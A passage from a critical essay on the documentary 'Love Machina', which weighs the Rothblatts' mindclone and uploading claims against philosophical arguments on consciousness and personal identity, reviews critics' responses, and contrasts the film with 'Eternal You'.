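Martine conceded in 2011 that the original person could only make a "best guess" about a mindclone's inner life from talking to it. She thought this was good enough, because she can't see into her wife's or her mother's mind either, and she is convinced that they love her. But part of the reason to believe them is that they have human brains like hers. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text in which people describe being in love, so we should expect it to talk well about love whether or not it feels anything.

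The wider dispute over AI consciousness was still unresolved in late 2026. In May, the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious (ScienceAlert, *Is AI Conscious?*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reported in November that Anthropic had told investors that possible AI sentience was a business risk, because treating its models well might mean accepting more restrictions than its competitors do. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called people who worry about the welfare of these models "completely idiotic". He argued that reproducing what a brain does is not the same as reproducing what it experiences. Some philosophers defended him, while others called his certainty "bizarre". Sandle (*Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, 2026) contrasted his view with Anthropic's new safeguards against abusive treatment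 of its models.

Expert opinion is similarly divided. In a 2020 survey of 1,092 philosophers, 39% said that some future AI systems will be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in a draft of his book *AI and Consciousness* that Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25% in 2023, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious.

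If Hinton is right, Bina48 may have become conscious when Terasem connected it to ChatGPT. But then the model was presumably conscious before it had processed any of Bina's mindfile, and it was answering millions of other people at the same time. Its consciousness wouldn't mean that Bina had been uploaded.

### Would it be Bina?

In another IEET essay, Martine argues that a person's identity is like a "fuzzy cloud" that covers any place where enough of their personality, memories, feelings, beliefs and values exist. Usually this is one brain, but she sees no reason why it couldn't be a brain and a computer at once.

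She then offers a short proof. Let *a* be a person's identity, *b* the memories and patterns of thought that define it, and *c* a mindclone with the same memories and patterns. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*, so the mindclone is the person. (She calls this rule the associative law, but it is transitivity.)

The rule works only if "=" means the same thing each time. Two copies of a novel have the same words, but someone can burn one without harming the other. Chalmers makes the point by imagining a molecule-for-molecule twin with exactly the same organisation and, he thinks, the same kind of experience. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. A mindclone with all of Bina's memories could likewise be a duplicate rather than Bina herself.

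Martine adds, sensibly, that the copy need not be exact, but this weakens the proof because "is similar enough to" is not transitive. On a paint chart, for example, each shade may look the same as the next even though the first is white and the last is grey.

Martine replies that people change all the time without becoming someone else, and that we don't doubt the identity of patients with amnesia, or even of those with Alzheimer's disease until its last stages. These cases seem to count against her. One obvious reason for regarding such patients as the same people is that they still have the same living bodies, even though many of their memories have gone, whereas a mindclone would have the memories without the body.

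She also compares mindclones to the Yiddish books that Aaron Lansky saved by having them digitised. Yiddish literature survived, as she says, because literature can survive in any copy, but the dispute is over whether a person can.

The problem is most obvious when the original is still alive. Chalmers imagines copying Dave into a computer without harming him, so that BioDave, the original, and DigiDave, the copy, both exist. BioDave seems to be Dave, and to own Dave's house. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it would be odd for him to become Dave when BioDave died. Martine expects constant updates to keep the two minds together, but she also told Hiscott that a mindclone might want to "divorce" its original, perhaps half the time. She would probably accept that one person can become two. The philosopher Derek Parfit took a related view. He held that when a person splits in two,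 the original isn't strictly identical to either of the resulting people but can survive as both, and that survival is what matters.

Chalmers also gives an argument that a person could survive uploading. Suppose that Dave has 1% of his brain replaced with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. No single step seems to kill him, so it's natural to say that he survives them all. If he would also survive a faster version, and then one that took seconds, it's hard to say why instant uploading would kill him. Chalmers leans towards optimism but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to have his brain destroyed in a scan. He considers gradual replacement the safest method. Reconstruction from records has no gradual stages, and he says an optimist would see it as waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would see it as making a copy.

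Philosophers are similarly divided over teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is survival and 31% the view that it is death. The result supports the Rothblatts more than one might expect, but the question assumed a perfect physical duplicate, and a mindfile holds far less information than such a duplicate would.

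If Bina died first, a machine that only behaved like her might comfort Martine a great deal, but a machine would do nothing for Bina unless it was conscious and was Bina herself. If both died and left behind two convincing programs with no inner life, the programs could exchange loving words for centuries with no one there to enjoy them.

### Cryonics, spacecasting and Kurzweil's dates

The couple have plans besides mindfiles. According to The Daily Beast, when someone in the film asks what they would do if one of them died early, Bina says she would go straight to the cryonics company Alcor. The film then spends some time there with Michael Perry.

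Cryonics is in some ways more promising than recordings, because a preserved brain might retain organisation that they leave out, including whatever is unconscious. If doctors could one day revive the brain itself, the result would also be much easier to accept as the same person. Alternatively, technicians could scan the brain and upload the scan. Chalmers discusses both possibilities, but warns that dying may destroy much of the information and that nobody knows whether cryonics preserves enough of it. A mindfile could at least help to check the result.

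Spacecasting means transmitting mindfiles into space by radio. In the film, Martine shows the antennas and compares the transmissions to messages in a bottle. The Daily Beast's critic thought this damaged her credibility. Spacecasting is a poor backup, because a radio signal weakens as it spreads, and someone would have to receive it, work out the format and have mindware. Even if the signal arrived intact, the recipient would only get the same mindfile that Terasem already has.

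These plans all depend on how soon the technology arrives, which is partly why Ray Kurzweil matters to the Rothblatts. He wrote the introduction to *Virtually Human* and gave Sillen an interview. In The Utah Review's *Sundance 2024*, Sillen recalls Kurzweil saying that the singularity would happen in 2029 and that medicine would cure all human disease by 2036.

Sillen probably has the first date slightly wrong. Hiscott links 2029 to Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and to a narrower forecast, that by then AI could pass the Turing test by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human. Kurzweil is better known for predicting the singularity around 2045. The Daily Beast also connects his singularity with brain implants that he expects in the 2030s.

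The narrower forecast has held up well. Wellyanto and colleagues cite experiments in which judges mistook GPT-4.5, playing an assigned character, for the human in 73% of games. Martine herself predicted to Hiscott in 2014 that the first fully conscious mindclone was about 20 years away, which would be around 2034. Nobody currently knows how to test whether a mindclone is conscious.

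## What Sillen says about AI, and how critics judged the film

Sillen's opinions about AI are milder than those of the people he filmed. In four interviews from around the time of the premiere, he often explains one of Martine's ideas and keeps talking, so it isn't always clear which views are his.

For example, he told Dropbox's blog that Martine thinks just being born, living and dying will one day seem "really old school". He then said that people will be around "in different iterations" long after they are gone. He was probably still describing Martine's view, but the blog repeated that sentence as a pull quote without attribution, so anyone skimming the page would take it for Sillen's own forecast.

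Sillen comes closest to endorsing the couple's plan in The Utah Review, where he says of the coming changes that "it seems it's a matter of when, not if". The line follows the reviewer's summary of the Rothblatts' beliefs, so he may have been paraphrasing them. He probably agreed to some extent, since he also praised Kurzweil's record and said Kurzweil's dates seemed possible. But he didn't say which technology he meant. Bina48 already had a language model, but that is little reason to be confident that a conscious mindclone, which did not yet exist, will follow.

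Sillen was more careful when Science & Film asked whether everyone might one day have something like Bina48. He said he didn't want to speak for the Rothblatts, then listed options he thought they had in mind: a biological body grown from stored DNA, a hologram or an avatar. He said robot bodies might become realistic in a few years, but he didn't know how realistic they were at the time.

Sillen speaks more plainly about the robot itself. In the same interview he calls Bina48 "a conversation starter" and says the idea was to get audiences talking about education in science, technology and the arts. He told Filmmaker Magazine that Duncan also uses it to raise the subject of who is missing from the technology industry. Bina48 has done well at starting conversations, but that is a much lower standard than Terasem's two hypotheses, because a robot could do it without preserving anything of Bina.

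Sillen also says AI mirrors the society that makes it, an idea he took from Martine's *Virtually Human*. He told Science & Film that this may be the film's important message. He connected it with Dinkins's worry about building AI in a country that hasn't secured basic civil rights. The comparison suits language models fairly well, since they learn from what people have written. It is less helpful for thinking about safety, because developers can build a system that does things nobody wanted.

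He told Dropbox that there is too much "doom and gloom" about AI and that the Rothblatts' optimism is missing from the conversation. He wanted the film to get people talking about guardrails and about who is represented in AI. He asked how we create guardrails, but he didn't propose a particular law, regulator or safety test in any of the four interviews. This leaves him without much of a position on AI safety, though that is no failing in a filmmaker, especially in a company blog post that was partly about how he stored his footage.

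Sillen told Filmmaker Magazine that Martine thinks there has never been a better time to be alive, because technology has solved so many problems. He agreed that this was true "statistically speaking", then joked that perhaps it had been true until that year. He was less enthusiastic about having a digital double of his own, telling Dropbox it was "definitely a little weird".

### How he says he kept his distance

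Sillen told Science & Film, "We're fans, but at the same time, we wanted to keep some objectivity." For that reason, he put little into the LifeNaut account he opened to see how it worked. He admitted to The Utah Review that he struggled to keep his distance because he liked the couple and respected what they were doing. He had already rejected the cut that felt like a fan film and decided not to edit the footage to make the robot seem smarter or stupider than it was.

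He conveyed the rest largely through tone. He told Filmmaker Magazine that much of the licensed music was meant to give "a little bit of a wink and a nod", as a way of asking whether we are really ready for this future. His "North star" was Michael Almereyda's *Marjorie Prime*, a 2017 drama about holograms that stand in for dead relatives. As Sillen remembers the ending, only the artificial people are left, looking out of a window, and he took from it the question "What have we done?"

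The composer, T. Griffin, had a similar aim. He told The Utah Review that the score should keep the audience balanced between embracing the Rothblatts' dreams and judging them more critically. He played the futuristic cues by hand on analog synthesizers to keep them on a human scale. His love theme begins on a romantic major seventh chord, then alternates between it and the minor version.

These were sincere efforts, and they may well have made a better film. But apart from the two editing decisions, they affect how viewers feel about the Rothblatts' claims and do little to help them find out whether the claims are true. Adding a minor chord, for example, doesn't explain what is wrong with reconstructive uploading. Claghorn, writing for the festival, called the crew's eye "nonjudgmental". She thought the main question was whether anyone should build such a thing, and said the film never explicitly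 raises it.

Filmmaker Magazine's interviewer asked Sillen whether he had been tempted to cover the critical debate about transhumanism. He said yes, but his example was the discarded Zoltan Istvan scene, which would have added another believer rather than a critic.

### Did the wink come across?

Paste gave the film 4.1 out of 10 and called it "almost as credulous as its subjects". Sillen has said that he and his colleagues were "not drinking the Kool-Aid, necessarily", and that most people understand that.

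The reviews suggest that many people didn't. Paste found the last part of the film "straight-faced". Todd Jorgenson of Cinemalogue, in the extract on Rotten Tomatoes, wrote that it shares the couple's "wide-eyed optimism". Some admirers liked this message. Johnson (2024), in *The 29th Nantucket Film Festival Day Two*, praised the film for challenging viewers to embrace AI's potential rather than fear it.

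HorrorBuzz (2024) offers the best evidence in Sillen's favor. Its review praises the "groovy musical choices" and describes a moment that prompts viewers to ask whether Bina48 is a real digital copy of a person or only an advanced photo album, so the film does raise some doubt.

Paste's reviewer also worried that stories like this one add to public confusion about what AI is. Kelly's *Love Machina Hot Docs 2024 Review* (2024) gives that worry some support. He thought it was becoming more likely that people could transfer their consciousness into robots, and he singled out the scene where ChatGPT makes an "astronomical" difference to how Bina48 communicates, although better conversation isn't evidence of a transfer. But Kelly is one viewer, and the critic in The Pop Break's *Sundance Film Festival Review* (2024) thought audiences would leave with no reason to believe that death will ever be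 optional.

The Pop Break's main complaint was that the film is a "puff piece" with product placement for Alcor and Tesla, whose cars and merchandise Martine likes. POV Magazine's *A Tale of Two A.I. Documentaries at Sundance* put the film somewhere between "docu-tainment and PR", and Barquin, in *Tell Me, Where Do I Exist?*, saw it turning into a commercial for Martine. Sillen told the Sundance audience before the screening that the film doesn't call AI good or bad, but treats it as already here and raises the question of how we should shape it. The Pop Break replied that this amounts to calling AI good.

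None of these critics says that a company paid for the coverage. Sillen told Dropbox the production was "truly independent", with a small team and a budget far below seven figures. If Martine wears a Tesla hat, a documentary about her can reasonably show it. The Alcor sequence is harder to defend, at least as The Pop Break describes it, with the couple talking about their love and about helping Alcor before a montage shows how great the company is. A few minutes with a scientist who doubts that freezing preserves enough of the brain would have made the sequence look much less like an advertisement.

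According to Claghorn, Martine said at the premiere that nobody could have captured the complications of their life better, though her praise could reflect a flattering portrait as well as an accurate one.

Barquin noticed that Bina gets much less attention than Martine, and learned little about her beyond her gardening and her interest in Octavia Butler. The Pop Break called her little more than a prop. This is awkward in a film about preserving Bina. Sillen told The Utah Review that he thought it "brilliant and subtle" of Martine to build a robot of Bina rather than herself, because of the conversations about representation that follow. Those conversations take up little of the film. The Pop Break estimated that the material on race lasts two or three minutes, although HorrorBuzz found the discussion of bias and diversity the most riveting part.

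### Outside voices

The Daily Beast was wrong to call the film "devoid of any outside voices". Its own review names Lisa Miller, a journalist who profiled Martine for New York magazine, and discusses Dinkins's comments on race. Miller is mildly sceptical on screen, saying that Martine's professional reputation has made people pay attention to her stranger ideas.

A narrower version of the complaint holds up better, namely that the film seems to include no one who argues that a mindfile could not preserve a person. None of the reviews mentions such a critic. Miller explains why people listen to Martine, Dinkins asks who gets to build these machines, and Kurzweil is an ally. The Pop Break mentions a philosopher or theologian, probably the monk Tenzin Priyadarshi, whose part was so brief and vague that the reviewer couldn't remember his field. Sillen could have included a critic without agreeing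 with them, and the Rothblatts would have had to respond.

### The transgender parallel

POV Magazine found it "a bit problematic" that the film draws a parallel between being transgender and being a robot, since changing one's body and identity is not much like feeding answers into a machine. The Pop Break quotes the trans critic Drew Gregory, who was frustrated by the suggestion that being trans makes Martine a futurist and pointed out that trans people, unlike humanoid robots, have always existed. The San Francisco Jewish Film Festival's programme note welcomed the same theme and linked trans experience with "boundless creativity".

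The comparison between being trans and futurism seems to be Martine's. The Pop Break describes a scene in which she makes it, and Sillen doesn't in any of the four interviews. It may well be true of her own life, since someone who has crossed one boundary that others thought fixed might be readier to question another.

Martine's transition doesn't work as an argument for uploading, because she kept the same living brain throughout. According to POV Magazine, Bina said that she had fallen in love with Martine's spirit and not her body, but Martine's spirit had never left her body.

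### The pig heart

United Therapeutics also works on growing organs in pigs for human patients, and in 2022 a man received a heart from a genetically modified pig. Paste reports that the film presents this as a marvel that saved his life and doesn't mention that he died two months later. (POV Magazine says he lived only a month. The operation was on 7 January and he died on 8 March, so Paste is right.)

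This omission is more serious than the questions of tone because it concerns a fact that viewers would want to know. The transplant was still a breakthrough, as POV Magazine says, and one sentence about the death would not have changed that. Sillen has said he cut most of the corporate material about United Therapeutics, so he may have shortened the story too much. But although he took care not to make the robot look better than it was, the editing made the transplant look better than it was. He doesn't discuss the omission in the interviews.

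### Too much technology, or too little

Sillen centered the film on the marriage because he didn't want to make a film about technology. Several critics thought the result was still a film about technology. In her Screen Zealots review, Moore (2024) called it "scientific and dry". IndieWire's Wilson Chapman, in the extract on Rotten Tomatoes, gave it a C and said its fixation on technological advancement left no room for interesting human feelings. Paste found the relationship scenes the least engaging, closer to a celebrity profile than to anything intimate.

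Other critics wanted more about the technology. The Pop Break complained of learning nothing about AI or the obstacles to immortality. According to Rotten Tomatoes, Murtada Elfadl wrote in Variety that most of the film's material on AI is available online, but that the film reveals a lot about people's tendency to flatter themselves.

Both complaints can be true of a film that covers a marriage, a robot, a drug company, cryonics and radio messages to space in 96 minutes. Sillen told Filmmaker Magazine that he had "10 pounds of film and a two pound bag" and had considered making a series.

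### The favourable reviews and the score

Reed enjoyed the film without believing in the project. He thought consciousness "seems a long way off" for Bina48 and had ethical doubts about growing human organs in pigs, but he found the family appealing and the film engaging throughout. He saw it as a portrait of dreamers whose ambition might move things forward even if they fail, which is close to what Sillen says he wanted.

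The Utah Review was warmer, calling the film "mesmerizing and riveting" and hoping that the Rothblatts' vision comes true. It also thought Sillen had made difficult technology understandable and given sceptics plenty of material. Salt Lake magazine admired the amount of detail. Johnson saw an inspiring story of hope and resilience, though he wrongly repeated the claim that Bina48 was the first robot modelled on a living person. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro had unveiled a remote-controlled copy of himself in 2006.

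In June 2026 Rotten Tomatoes gave the film a score of 23%, based on 13 reviews, and had no audience ratings. The score is the share of reviews that are favourable, in this case three out of 13, so a lukewarm review lowers it as much as a harsh one.

The score is based on only 13 reviews, so changing one from unfavourable to favourable would have raised it to 31%. Even if the 13 were a random sample of critics, which they aren't, the true share of favourable opinion could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. Reed, Johnson, Kelly, The Utah Review, HorrorBuzz and Salt Lake magazine all liked the film, so the site must leave out some of these six or count them as negative. The score is decent evidence that the film didn't win over most of the critics who saw it, but very weak evidence of what the public would think.

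### *Eternal You*

Another documentary about AI and death, *Eternal You*, played at Sundance in 2024. Directed by the German filmmakers Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck, it is about companies that sell simulations of the dead to the people who miss them. One of these companies, Project December, makes clients feel they are exchanging long messages with the person they have lost, according to RogerEbert.com's *Eternal You Documentary Film Review*. POV Magazine describes a man who texts with an imitation of his dead girlfriend, and a Korean mother who hugs her dead daughter in virtual reality. A video of that reunion has had at least 35 million views.

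Block and Riesewieck included the kind of critics that Sillen left out. Screen Daily's *What to do with AI which resurrects the dead?* says that they interviewed creators, users and experts. POV Magazine describes a therapist who warns that people need to mourn to move on, and that a simulation doesn't let them. Brady (2024), in *Eternal You*, quotes Sherry Turkle of MIT, who says that "we are being offered something that diminishes us". Brady also quotes Justin Harrison, a company founder, who expects the surviving services to be those best at turning the dead into a business.

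With critics on screen, *Eternal You* is a much more suspicious film than *Love Machina*. The BFI describes its subject as corporate exploitation, and The Film Verdict says it leans towards caution. Paste called it a "counterpoint documentary" to *Love Machina*. POV Magazine also preferred it, but found it "rather alarmist" and doubted that either film would change the mind of anyone who already knew the subject. The therapist's warning is plausible, but showing how often these programs do harm would take a study of bereaved users.

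The commercial criticism also applies less well to the Rothblatts. LifeNaut's mindfiles are free, and the couple have spent money on Bina48 for years. Paste suspects they want publicity, users and investors, but it doesn't show that they make money from mindfiles.

Paste compares the companies in *Eternal You* to mediums, except that the companies can ask customers for facts about the dead instead of guessing. POV Magazine noticed a related trick in the imitation girlfriend's messages, which were specific enough to feel familiar and vague enough to avoid mistakes. This is hard for a grieving person to notice. The magazine thought Bina48's rambling worked in the same way.

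Bina is alive and can check the robot's imitation of her, which gave Sillen an opportunity that Block and Riesewieck didn't have. POV Magazine roughly compared the robot's speech with Bina's in interviews and old clips, and found the robot unconvincing. None of the reviews describes a scene in which Bina judges the robot's answers herself.
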